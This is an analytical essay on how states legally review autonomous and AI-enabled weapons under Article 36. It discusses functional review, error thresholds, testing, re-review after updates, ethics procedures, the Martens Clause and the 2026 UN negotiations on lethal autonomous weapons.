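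Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, shows how much a description of software can contain. *Easier Said Than Done* (Brown and Metcalf, 2014), written by two former legal advisers to American military cyber commands, explains how it worked. After infecting a computer, it mapped the network and copied itself to other machines. It then checked whether the computer was running industrial controls and whether they operated centrifuges matching the ones Iran was thought to use. If so, it abruptly changed the centrifuges' speed until they broke, while sending false readings to the people monitoring them. It also spread to many computers outside Iran, apparently without damaging them.

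A lawyer with an accurate account of that design could have foreseen both the damage and the spread. She could have seen from the targeting criteria which machines were at risk, and from the copying mechanism that civilian computers would carry the program. CCDCOE's *Scenario 10*, a worked example from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, contains a similar analysis of malware that is not designed to tell civilian from military infrastructure on the way to its target. It treats this feature as raising the question of whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate.

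Brown and Metcalf, who were not writing about AI, give another reason to value documents. Spying on a network and attacking it often require identical techniques and frequently differ only in intention. They therefore recommend judging a cyber tool by its primary purpose and its use in context. Running the software would not show what its users intend to do with it, so reviewers need a statement of intended use. Similarly, a drone's behaviour on a test range does not show whether the army plans to send it over open desert or a market town.

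The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), by Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, applies the precedent directly to AI. It recommends borrowing experts' proposed structured frameworks for examining cyber weapons, which use one method to record a program's design, technical characteristics and performance. It also points to toolkits of past incidents and hypothetical cases, and to Germany's practice of reviewing cyber tools alongside the planning of particular operations, so the lawyer knows the target and the surroundings when she reads the file.

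The analogy is strongest for coded behaviour. Stuxnet's programmers wrote its targeting criteria, so somebody could copy them accurately into a document. A trained model has no such written criteria, so its developers can describe only how they trained it and how it performed. Vestner and Borgesano accept that states must apply greater diligence to systems that learn, and that realistic simulation is difficult for both cyber tools and AI.

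### Which circumstances matter

A condition on use protects civilians only if the reviewer has identified the circumstances in which the weapon fails. Reviewers can often do this for conventional weapons. For example, the Belgian commission has used impact studies to recommend safety distances for non-lethal projectiles. The commission knew from physics that distance mattered, because a projectile slows as it travels.

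Goussac and Liivoja agree that a robust review must identify the conditions in which forces can use a system lawfully. They doubt that established methods of testing and evaluation transfer easily to AI. A model may perform worse when conditions differ from its training data, and its developers may be unable to determine which differences matter. If someone has tampered with the training data, the model may misclassify targets in ways that ordinary tests do not reveal.

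Even Buchan's ground vehicle illustrates the difficulty. Speed, terrain and weather can each be favourable or unfavourable, which makes eight combinations, and the example gives results for two. A commander who wants to drive slowly over stable ground in the rain would not know whether the vehicle can recognise civilians. A careful reviewer could solve this by approving only the favourable combination until tests cover the others.

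That solution fails if the list omits the circumstance that matters. Shaya's radar network did badly in new places partly because it relied on the ground around each vehicle. A checklist for a drone with the same fault might specify clear weather and a flat road. A commander could satisfy every item and still send the drone somewhere its recognition did not work. The limit of 87 targets per 1,000 objects would fail there too, because it assumes the two error rates stay the same.

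### The burden of proof

Buchan answers that reviewers do not have to find the hidden circumstance themselves. Buchan recognises that AI may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings, or mistake a school bus for a military transport because an enemy has altered the bus's appearance. These problems place a "significant burden" on technical experts, who must satisfy reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If the experts cannot, reviewers may limit the system to defensive use, confine it to stable and predictable environments, or require direct human control throughout. If those limits are impossible or inadequate, reviewers may conclude that any use of the system would be unlawful.

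This answers part of the objection well. Broad restrictions can reduce the danger even when nobody knows why a model fails. A drone that may attack only incoming missiles far out at sea will encounter few lorries, so what it has learned about them will rarely matter. It also makes sense to put the burden on the experts, who have better access to the training records than the lawyers do. Under German policy, a weapon's introduction also depends on whether there is a "sufficiently broad range of meaningful operational scenarios" for its lawful use, so a system that needed too many restrictions would fail that test.

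The burden is hard to apply consistently, however, because developers cannot always explain learned behaviour. Reviewers who insisted on a full explanation would have to restrict or reject most systems that use learned recognition. If they accepted good test results instead, they still would not know whether the tests had covered the circumstances that matter. Article 36 does not specify how much evidence is enough or who must provide it.

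Reviewers can object to a missing record only if they notice it is missing. Assaad and Dorsey report that developers are building and deploying military AI outside the normal discipline of systems engineering, so some of the records a complete file needs may never have existed. A lawyer can withhold approval until she gets the error weighting, but only if she or her advisers think to ask for it. Otherwise, a file that omits it will look complete. The British check might not help, since a procurement team can confirm that a lawyer has understood the documents without knowing what the developer left out.

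## The case for testing behaviour and reviewing throughout a system's life

A test can expose a choice that nobody wrote down. If a drone dives on a farmer's lorry during a trial, the reviewers learn that such lorries are at risk, even if the error weighting behind the mistake isn't in the file. Damian Copeland and Lauren Sanders, who have both served as legal officers in the Australian Army, and Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, think reviews of autonomous weapons can work if lawyers help set the tests and review the system again as it changes.

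Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, illustrate what a conventional review leaves out by comparing two uses of the same heavy machine gun. When a soldier fires it, reviewers presume that the soldier will obey the law on whom to shoot. When a machine fires it in self-defence, reviewers have to examine how the system would tell civilians from combatants and spare enemies who are out of action.

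A *functional review* fills this gap by identifying which legally regulated tasks the machine performs and testing each against a legal standard. Copeland describes it in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024) as an addition to the traditional steps. It covers only the tasks that the rules on attack regulate, so a drone's engine or radio matters only if it affects how the drone performs those tasks.

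Goussac and Liivoja's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Lieber Institute, 2025) describes a further use for the approach. Reviewers can start from whether international law regulates what the software does, without first arguing over whether it is a "weapon". Targeting software that officials might otherwise classify as office equipment would still get a review.

### One task from start to finish

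The imagined drone that hunts military vehicles takes over several tasks from soldiers. It recognises vehicles, which includes telling an army lorry from a civilian one. It also decides when to dive and can abort. Reviewers have to separate these tasks because different rules govern them.

The rule of distinction and the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target both govern this task. Sanders and Copeland suggest a matrix with a line for each rule, showing what data the system needs to comply and how light, smoke, distance and terrain affect its performance. Engineers can use the same matrix to decide what to train the system on.

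Next, someone must turn the rule into a measurable standard, and the treaty gives no number. In the Galić case, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required a "reasonable belief" that a target was lawful. At least two states' rules of engagement require "reasonable certainty". Sanders and Copeland think a state might hold a machine to a higher standard than reasonable belief for ethical and policy reasons.

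Suppose the reviewers decide that the drone may mistake no more than 1% of civilian lorries for military ones. That figure is a value choice, because a stricter limit would protect more civilian drivers but let more enemy lorries through. Some lawyers would avoid picking a figure by requiring the machine to do at least as well as a trained human operator. The choice of operator would still determine the permitted error rate, because a soldier under fire makes more mistakes than an analyst with an hour to study the pictures.

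The result also depends on how the reviewers calculate the error rate. If one civilian lorry in ten is army surplus, and the drone misidentifies 5.5% of those and 0.5% of the others, its average error rate is exactly 1%, so it meets the 1% limit. But drivers of surplus lorries face eleven times the risk of other drivers. The drone would fail if the reviewers applied the limit to each kind of lorry separately.

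Testing can then begin. Sanders and Copeland cite a proposal to start with a review of the code and move on to simulation and physical trials, so that developers discover failures early. Reading the code will help more with the abort procedure than with the learned recognition model. Copeland wants the trials to use realistic scenarios that match the weapon's expected use, with variations in terrain, weather and tactics. The results might look like this:

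| Test conditions | Military lorries recognised | Civilian lorries mistaken for military | Within the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road, clear air, 300 metres | 96% | 0.6% | Yes |
| Town, clear air, 300 metres | 94% | 2.1% | No |
| Open road, smoke, 300 metres | 61% | 4.5% | No |
| Open road, smoke, 30 metres | 92% | 0.9% | Yes |

The two distances come from Sanders and Copeland's example of a drone that meets its standard at 300 metres in clear air but only at 30 metres through smoke or cloud. The other figures are invented. Sanders and Copeland would want reviewers to restrict the drone's use accordingly. Here, the reviewers would keep it out of towns and forbid it to attack through smoke until it was within 30 metres. If they had chosen a limit of 3%, the drone could also have attacked in towns.

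The restriction for smoke shows why reviewers cannot consider each task entirely on its own. A drone flying at 30 metres a second takes ten seconds to reach a lorry 300 metres away, but only one second to reach a lorry 30 metres away. If the operator's video arrives two seconds late, she cannot stop a mistaken attack at the shorter range, which is the only range at which the drone meets the standard for distinction in smoke. Copeland's list of elements includes deciding how much human control the system needs to be lawful. At that step, the reviewers might require the operator to approve each attack made through smoke.

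After approval, the armed forces would have to keep checking what the drone struck, from its footage or on the ground, and compare the results with the trials. Article 36 (2016), a campaign group named after the treaty provision, recommends procedures that trigger another review whenever new evidence of harm emerges. If the drone began hitting civilian lorries on open roads in clear weather, its record would show that the trials had missed something.

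### Australia's guide and the expert meetings

Australia has gone further than most countries in putting this approach into official guidance. In March 2024, Copeland, then the Australian Defence Force's director of operations and international law, reported that the force had revised its internal guide to legal reviews. The first part defines terms and assigns responsibilities, and the second explains the traditional steps to the lawyers who carry them out. A new third part, based on functional review, covers autonomous weapons and other emerging technology. Copeland said the force would try out the functional step over the following 12 to 24 months.

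Under an earlier rule, the Australian Department of Defence required a review before a new or "materially modified" weapon entered service. The 2024 guide, which Buchan quotes, extends the review of an autonomous weapon so that it runs "from its inception, through acquisition and during its in-service use". This matches the three stages Copeland proposes, in which lawyers first tell designers about the state's legal obligations, then determine whether the finished weapon is lawful, and afterwards monitor whether it remains so.

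The Australian Department of Defence's wider AI policy, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), also calls for responsible use at every stage of a system's life. The Conversation's *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) welcomes the policy's commitment to Article 36 reviews but describes the document as more like a statement of intent.

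Australia has also tried to interest other states. Its defence force hosted an expert meeting in Sydney in March 2023 with government representatives, academics, people from industry and organisations such as the ICRC. Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski describe the preparation in the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024). Researchers read every written submission states had made to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons between 2013 and 2023. They found that positions on legal review had hardly developed in that time, and drew up 18 points for discussion. The participants expanded these into 30 "elements of possible good practice".

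Some participants wanted the people using a weapon, and their legal advisers, to know the conditions for which reviewers had approved it. These might include the operational setting, the command arrangements and the expected threat. Buchan reports from the meeting's record that this would help users recognise when they needed another review and when ordinary legal advice would do. The meeting identified two related problems for further work: which modifications require another review, and where a review ends and day-to-day legal advice begins.

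Copeland chaired the second Sydney meeting, in April 2024. Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report that eight states took part: Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their experts discussed drawing on several disciplines, industry's role, weapon security and information sharing. They also discussed whether a legal review is best understood as a continuing process or a single outcome.

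A third meeting followed in Geneva in March 2025, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The good practices are voluntary, and Wolf and colleagues describe the participants as a community of like-minded states. Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine were not among the eight states at the second meeting, so its discussions offer little evidence of how some of the states most involved in recent drone warfare would review their weapons.

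### When a change calls for a new review

States already agree that some modifications require another review, but they describe those modifications differently. The British rule covers any change in a system's use or capability. A Belgian officer quoted on the ICRC's law and policy blog said Belgium reviews a weapon again when a modification, such as an added accessory, alters its function. In the US Army, a weapon's original legal opinion becomes invalid if soldiers substantially change the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects.

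These rules are hard to apply to software that an enemy is trying to fool. At a symposium in May 2025, lawyers and engineers discussed a scenario in which the enemy put tyres on its tanks and an autonomous weapon's sensors no longer recognised the tanks. The weapon needed a software update, and the enemy could then change its disguise again. Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough, two US Army officers, describe the scenario in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. They think forces may need to make such updates in hours, not weeks or months.

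Buchan would require a new review only when a weapon undergoes a *material change*, judged case by case, or when the state's legal obligations change. Buchan rejects the idea that AI weapons need continuous review throughout their lives. The material-change threshold saves reviewers from re-examining a weapon after every trivial repair.

With the tyres, it is difficult to say which changes are material. Engineers might retrain the model on pictures of tanks covered in tyres, or lower the decision threshold so that the weapon attacks on weaker evidence. Either way, its function would still be to find and destroy tanks, so a rule based on function might not require a review. Yet an engineer could lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 in seconds, and that would change the implied weight of a wrongful strike from nine missed targets to about two and a third.

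Retraining can also unintentionally shift risk onto civilians. For example, the update might enable the weapon to recognise disguised tanks but raise the share of civilian objects it wrongly flags from 1% to 3%. On a road with 980 civilian objects, the number flagged would rise from about ten to about 29. That change seems material by any reasonable definition, but the engineers would discover it only by testing the updated model.

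The main weakness of reviewing a system only when it changes materially is that somebody has to recognise the change as material before the reviewers see it, and when behaviour is learned, a small edit can have large effects. Continuous review avoids this problem, but lawyers could not study every update at the pace McKee and Colclough describe.

A workable compromise would be to repeat the tests in the matrix after every update and have lawyers review the system when a result gets worse or the enemy's tactics create a new risk. The old tests would probably not include civilian lorries carrying tyres, so someone would have to add that case. Sanders and Copeland also propose a graduated approach, in which lawyers in the field would build on the earlier reviews to assess small operational changes, and central government would handle larger ones, such as the introduction of machine learning.

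McKee and Colclough want to move some of the review work closer to the fighting for a different reason. They think the US Army's central review office is a single point of failure that cannot keep pace with innovation at the front. They suggest that lawyers attached to units carry out preliminary reviews and that higher levels give final approval as the weapon matures. Headquarters could also review a basic system once and let regional commands review modifications to it. Their third option is a faster central board that uses AI to help sort and prioritise cases. They leave open when retraining a lawful system on new enemy tactics should require another review.

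Buchan accepts that commanders can carry out reviews with their legal advisers, but doubts that they will have the technical knowledge to judge complex AI or be able to consult the right experts from the battlefield. Reviewing the basic system centrally would partly address this concern. Headquarters could set the error limits and supply the tests in advance, so that a lawyer in the field would only have to check the results.

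### Systems that learn in service

If a weapon learns while in service, its behaviour can change without anyone installing an update. Lundgren and Wood doubt that such weapons can ever be adequately tested. McFarland and Assaad (2023) are more open to them, but only under conditions that depend on the legal risk created by what the weapon can learn.

A single review before deployment would require reviewers to foresee everything the weapon might encounter, what it would learn from each encounter and whether the resulting behaviour would be lawful. McFarland and Assaad think this is probably impossible for all but the most tightly constrained systems. Many commentators therefore favour periodic reviews in the field. But Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful weapons from being used at all, and a drone that learns a new way of attacking between reviews may use it before anyone has approved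 it.

McFarland and Assaad conclude that field reviews are consistent with Article 36 only if each one covers the weapon's present behaviour and everything the weapon could reasonably learn before the next review. A state that reviews its drones monthly must be confident about what they can learn in a month. If it is not, it has to restrict the learning or review them more often.

They also distinguish between learning to do the same thing better and learning to do something legally different. A weapon that learned to aim slightly ahead of a moving target would not strictly need another review, provided the improvement did not increase the risk of unlawful behaviour. But designers should prevent it from learning to attack closer to civilians than the original review assumed, even if that would destroy more targets. Any learning that changed the kind of risk to civilians, or increased the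 risk, would require another human review.

The distinction is useful, but a limit on attacks near civilians works only while the weapon can recognise civilians. If the same learning process also changes how the weapon recognises people, the weapon could appear to obey the limit while failing to detect the civilians the limit protects. Designers could reduce this danger by letting the aiming software learn while keeping the recognition model fixed.

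If a hundred drones learn separately, they can also end up behaving differently from one another, and McFarland and Assaad ask how reviewers could examine each of them during a war. Weapons that automatically report what they have learned might help, although the designers would still have to decide which changes to report. For now, a state can avoid most of these difficulties by collecting data in the field, retraining the model at home and testing one new version before sending it to every drone.

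### Cost, delay and independence

Repeated testing is expensive. A test matrix with five distances, four kinds of weather, three kinds of terrain, and both day and night has 120 combinations. At 100 vehicle passes per combination, a full set of trials takes 12,000 passes, and even that may be too few to measure rare errors. Simulation can reduce the cost if it resembles the real world closely enough. Boulanin considers the technical and financial burden a strong reason for states to cooperate and share ways of making tests cheaper. Manufacturers may already hold extensive performance data, as Goussac and Liivoja point out, but contracts and property rights can prevent reviewers from using it.

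Delay can also lead to deaths, because soldiers may face tanks that their own weapons cannot recognise while lawyers consider an update. Copeland's early stage would help with new weapons, because designers who know the legal standard from the start are less likely to need a late redesign. It would help less with an unexpected disguise, so for that case states need to agree beforehand on what engineers may change without approval and who can approve other changes.

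Early involvement risks making reviewers part of the design team. A lawyer who helped choose the 1% limit and the test scenarios would later have to judge whether they were good enough. She might be reluctant to reject a weapon she had spent three years helping to build. Supporters of the approach were already aware of this concern, since the independence of reviewers was one of six themes the researchers found in states' submissions before the first Sydney meeting. Article 36 recommends involving independent bodies in enforcing compliance.

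A ministry could have one lawyer advise the designers and another, uninvolved in the project, decide on approval. The second lawyer could also order trials the developers had not seen, so that they could not train the system to pass them. Separating the roles requires more people with the right knowledge, and they are scarce. Copeland helped devise functional review, directed the Australian military office responsible for operations and international law, and chaired the second Sydney meeting. *Legal review of autonomous weapons*, an episode of the Law and the Future of War podcast, also introduces Copeland as a director of a private legal practice that reviews new weapons technology. In a smaller defence ministry, the only lawyer who understands a system well enough to review it may be the one who helped design it.

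## The case that legal review cannot settle value choices

People can know exactly how an autonomous weapon behaves and still disagree about whether it should behave that way. Suppose the reviewers of the imagined drone have its decision threshold, training records and full trial results, so they know roughly how often it will strike a civilian lorry. Someone still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. There are two separate arguments that a legal review cannot make this decision. The first is that existing law leaves the answer open. The second is that the decision is partly ethical, and Article 36 covers only legal questions.

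### What the law leaves open

In July 2026, Goussac and Liivoja described legal reviews of military AI as essential but insufficient. They consider reviews essential partly because the law requires them, and not only through Article 36. Under an article common to all four Geneva Conventions, states undertake to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. In their view, a state that fields military AI without assessing whether its forces can use it lawfully has failed to take a reasonable step to prevent violations. This duty extends beyond new weapons and continues after use begins, so it could cover a targeting program that officials do not regard as a weapon, or a model that engineers retrain after approval.

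Goussac and Liivoja's main reservation is that legal review applies existing rules rather than making new ones. Because each state conducts its own reviews, the process also does not bring states closer to a shared interpretation of those rules. Goussac and Liivoja list several questions that national reviews cannot resolve alone, such as how much human involvement the law should require and which uses of military AI states should rule out. They think better review methods can help but would not remove this limit. Liivoja also supports functional review, which is compatible with this position because a test can measure an error rate without establishing what rate states should accept.

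The imagined drone illustrates the problem. Suppose two states buy it to attack lorries on an enemy supply route that some civilians also use. The drones are identical except for their decision thresholds, and the scores are calibrated. Over several months, 1,000 military lorries travel the route, with these invented results:

| Decision threshold | Military lorries struck | Civilian lorries struck |
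|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 900 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 804 | 1 |

At the lower threshold, the system destroys 96 more military lorries and hits four more civilian ones, or 24 military lorries for each additional civilian lorry. That exchange is acceptable under the first state's threshold, which implies that a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, but not under the second state's, which implies that it is ninety-nine times as bad.

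Reviewers in both states could approve their drones. Humanitarian law doesn't specify how likely it must be that a vehicle is a military objective before someone may attack it, and a lawyer could plausibly find that either threshold meets a standard of "reasonable belief". Yet civilian drivers on this route are five times as likely to be killed by mistake under the first state's setting.

The usual definition of feasible precautions, which appears in several weapons treaties, takes military as well as humanitarian considerations into account. The duty to take such precautions therefore does not require the stricter setting merely because raising a threshold only means changing a number. It would if the change had no military disadvantage, but the first state can argue that the 96 extra lorries were carrying shells to guns that were firing on its towns. The law would rule out a threshold chosen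 carelessly or set so low that no reasonable attacker would rely on it, but the state would still have to choose among the remaining settings on other grounds.

The range also differs between states, because a review covers every rule of international law that binds the state conducting it. Buchan gives the example of an AI system that watches a crowded city for threats. Humanitarian law permits armies to gather information, which they may need to distinguish fighters from civilians. Human rights law raises further questions, including whether the right to privacy applies outside a state's territory and whether combatants have that right during a conflict. States that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights may also have to satisfy an eight-part test that the European Court of Human Rights applies to mass surveillance. Reviewers in two countries could therefore reach different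 conclusions about the same software without either making a mistake.

Lawyers who write a 1% error limit into a test matrix decide how much error is acceptable for one weapon in one country. But they cannot derive that figure from the treaty, and their colleagues abroad may choose 3%. Reviewers can also identify the choice and refer it to a minister with the authority to make it. That is a benefit, and it is consistent with Goussac and Liivoja's argument, which concerns what states should decide together. It may satisfy anyone who thinks each state should set its own level of caution, but it will not satisfy those who think civilians should have the same protection from mistakes regardless of which army operates the drones.

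### Why ethics falls outside Article 36

The second argument would hold even if treaties were more detailed. Buchan reads Article 36 as requiring only a legal assessment. Reviewers do not have to examine whether a weapon is efficient or worth its price, or when policy should allow forces to use it. They also do not have to assess the weapon ethically, whether against general moral standards or against governments' published principles for responsible military AI.

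The distinction matters most for objections unrelated to accuracy. Some people think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, however rarely it makes mistakes, because only someone who understands what it means to take a life should make that decision. Better trial results would not answer this objection. On Buchan's reading of Article 36, a reviewer could share it and still have no basis for refusing the weapon.

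There are good reasons to keep legal and ethical assessments apart. Military lawyers have no special authority on moral questions, and a commander might take a finding of illegality less seriously if it seemed to rest on a lawyer's personal convictions. But separation also has drawbacks. In New Zealand, for example, a legal objection can stop a purchase, while an ethical objection can do so only if another procedure gives it that power. Officials may also treat legal approval as a general endorsement, even though the reviewers never considered whether the weapon's error rate was morally acceptable.

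### The Martens Clause

Some lawyers and campaigners argue that the law itself requires reviewers to consider ethics. They rely on the Martens Clause, named after a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. In cases that treaties do not cover, the modern version in Additional Protocol I keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

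On one view, states must comply with humanity and public conscience as standards in their own right. Buchan attributes this view to Mohamed Shahabuddeen and Christopher Weeramantry, two judges who dissented from the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. If they are right, reviewers must measure every new weapon against both standards. Buchan accepts that this would strongly constrain weapons that target individuals autonomously, because humans have less control over their use of lethal force.

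*Heed the Call*, a 2018 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues that a machine cannot feel compassion or respect human dignity, so letting an autonomous weapon decide to kill would violate the principles of humanity. As evidence of the public conscience, it cites opposition to these weapons from the public, scientists, religious leaders and governments.

Buchan thinks state practice does not support this interpretation, and treats the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules. The United States went further in limiting the clause's role, stating at UN talks in 2015 that it is not a rule prohibiting any particular weapon, "much less a weapon that does not currently exist". The United Kingdom took a similar position on nuclear weapons in 1995. It accepted that a weapon is not lawful just because no treaty bans it, but argued that anyone claiming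 a weapon is unlawful must identify a customary rule against it.

The clause could affect a review even if it is only an aid to interpretation. In the Kupreškić case of 2000, which Buchan cites, judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia declined to treat humanity and public conscience as independent sources of law, but held that courts should refer to these principles when a rule of humanitarian law is not precise enough. They also suggested that a series of attacks, each of doubtful legality, might together be unlawful because of their cumulative effect on civilians.

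That reasoning suits autonomous weapons well, because a threshold applies to every vehicle that every drone examines, whereas a soldier who mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one makes one error. A reviewer who followed the tribunal could ask how many civilian lorries the fleet would strike in a year and use the total to interpret what "feasible" precautions require. This would give her a legal reason to prefer the stricter setting in a doubtful case.

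The Martens Clause would not show a reviewer where the acceptable range of error rates ends. Two reviewers who both take the principle of humanity seriously could disagree about whether destroying 96 more enemy supply lorries justifies destroying four more civilian ones, since the supplies may also lead to deaths. Public conscience is even harder to apply. Opinion surveys usually measure opposition to weapons that kill without human control, and few people have a view on whether a drone should fire at a confidence level of 0.9 or 0.99. The clause therefore gives more support to a general ban on machines targeting people than to any particular error rate.

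### Ethics procedures inside defence ministries

Some governments examine ethical questions separately from legal review. Australia's best-known procedure comes from *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a technical report that Devitt and three colleagues published in 2021 for the defence department's science organisation. The report grew out of a 2019 workshop in Canberra with about a hundred people from government, industry, universities and other organisations. It groups ethical questions under five headings: responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability.

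The method gives project teams three tools. Teams start with a checklist covering, among other things, the military setting where they plan to use the AI, the decisions it will support and how it will work with human operators. They then list ethical problems in a risk matrix, with an action, a deadline and a responsible person for each. For larger or riskier projects, the contractor also writes a plan for meeting legal and ethical requirements throughout the work.

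For the drone, the matrix could include a line explaining how the developers chose the threshold and naming the person who must justify it, even if an engineer picked it for convenience. But the method does not specify an acceptable ratio of wrongful strikes to missed targets. Projects also did not have to use the method, because it was set out in a technical report and not in official policy.

The UK's procedure has more force. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) sets rules for the ministry and the armed forces, and the first part of this one is a directive they must follow. JSP 936 applies five ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022, which include responsibility, reliability, and the mitigation of bias and harm. Teams must assess ethical risks while a system is being developed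 and used, and the main defence organisations must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI.

A British team that ignored the directive would break the ministry's own rules, and suppliers may have to follow parts that the ministry writes into their contracts. But the directive is not international law. The ministry can amend it without consulting other states, and the family of a lorry driver killed abroad could not rely on it as a treaty obligation. It also covers only British forces.

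Governments have published shared principles too, including the US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* of 2023. States that endorse the declaration make a political commitment but accept no new legal duty. On Buchan's reading, a reviewer who found that a drone fell short of such principles would not have found a breach relevant to Article 36.

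Ethics procedures and legal reviews can still support each other. A legal reviewer could ask for the risk matrix and learn about a threshold that the technical description omits. If the ethics team sets a maximum error rate, the ministry can make it binding on commanders by writing it into the rules of engagement. But a ministry under pressure to field a weapon quickly can relax its own limit.

### The call for international limits

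Organisations that want a treaty argue that states should agree on some of these choices in advance. Since 2021, the ICRC has urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those designed or used to target people. It also wants states to restrict other autonomous weapons by limiting, for example, the types of target, the area and duration of an attack, and use near civilians. In August 2026, it published a working paper on what a binding agreement should contain (ICRC, 2026).

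Human Rights Watch and Article 36 both want to ban systems that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and to require users of other systems to keep that control in practice.

Limits like these would take some choices away from designers without setting a decision threshold. If states allowed autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, the drone could hunt tanks but probably not ordinary lorries. No designer would then have to decide how sure the drone must be that a lorry is military. If states allowed attacks only where no civilians were present, a threshold of 0.9 would endanger far fewer people, but most of the enemy's supply lorries would get through unless soldiers attacked them in another way. States would make that trade-off once, in a treaty that bound every state that joined.

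Several governments, including the United Kingdom, reply that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarises Guardian reporting that the United States largely favours letting each state impose its own controls in line with that law.

The rules on attack apply to every weapon, including ones their drafters never imagined, and they set no numerical limits because circumstances vary so much. An error rate that would be reckless on a market road might be reasonable for a ship defending itself against incoming missiles far from shore. A fixed limit could also stop forces from using an autonomous weapon when it would harm fewer civilians than the alternative.

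This is a good argument against writing a single threshold into a treaty, but the ICRC and the campaigners are not asking for a single threshold. It is less persuasive against limits on targets and places, since states already accept absolute bans on blinding lasers and poison. The argument also depends on national authorities applying the general rules carefully to each system, so the states that rely on it need thorough reviews most.

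### The September 2026 text

States have been discussing these limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on particular weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the parties asked a group of government experts in 2023 to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let the group write possible rules without deciding whether they would be binding. In September 2025, Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate from the draft, and a year later the number had passed 70.

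The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, examines the report's central definition. The definition covers any combination of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can find, choose and fatally attack a target without an operator intervening.

Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which would have excluded equipment that helps a weapon without being necessary to it. Sari's example is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery that can fire without it. The chair believed that the new wording means the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a network, one sensor may find a target today and a different one tomorrow, so it may be impossible to list the weapon's parts in advance. Read literally, the definition could cover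 any equipment that can contribute to an attack, and states might then have to review that equipment under Article 36. Sari finds it unclear whether the group intended this.

The wider definition could help reviewers find value choices in software that officials now leave out of legal review. A program that only ranks vehicles for inspection affects which drivers are in danger, even if another program decides to fire. The ICRC called the draft definition essential and urged states not to weaken or narrow it.

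The chair also put the group's understanding of the text on record. According to an automatically generated United Nations transcript, whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, not on its designers' purpose or its primary function. A system still meets the definition if personnel give it a category of targets and it decides which objects in that category to attack. The imagined drone would qualify, because an officer chooses the category "military lorry" and the drone chooses which lorries to attack.

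The group had disagreed about how to present legal review. In March 2026, the draft described the measures in the section covering reviews as ones for states to take "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, pointed out that Article 36 already makes reviews a legal obligation. It asked the group to delete the phrase so that the whole section could become the basis for binding rules.

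In September, paragraph 37 covered legal reviews. Before the adoption, Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, listed it among the paragraphs that use the word "must". According to the transcript, Turkey said that these paragraphs reflect only duties a state already has, and that each state conducts reviews according to its own obligations. Turkey also said that references to human control and judgement do not create standards beyond existing humanitarian law, and that the report does not require anyone to share source code or training data.

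Turkey spoke only for itself, and other governments may read the text more ambitiously. But if Turkey's reading prevails, reviewers will have more equipment to examine and no new standard for judging it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticised the report for not fully reflecting the group's progress, but called it a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

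### The November 2026 review conference

At a review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, governments had to decide what to do with the text. Fifty states, including France, Germany and Brazil, had called in October for a strict mandate to negotiate. Bot Mutiny reports that the Irish-led group wanted three negotiating sessions in 2027, totalling 25 days, and a draft protocol by the end of that year.

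Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate changed during the week. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates were discussing replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". They were also discussing a sentence limiting the agreement mainly to clarifying or codifying existing law, with new rules added only "where necessary".

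An agreement that only codified existing law might help reviewers interpret that law consistently, but it would leave open the same choices the law leaves open now.

Supporters of a treaty made further concessions during the night. They changed the protocol to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and then to one that would simply include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases were gone by 3:30 on Saturday morning.

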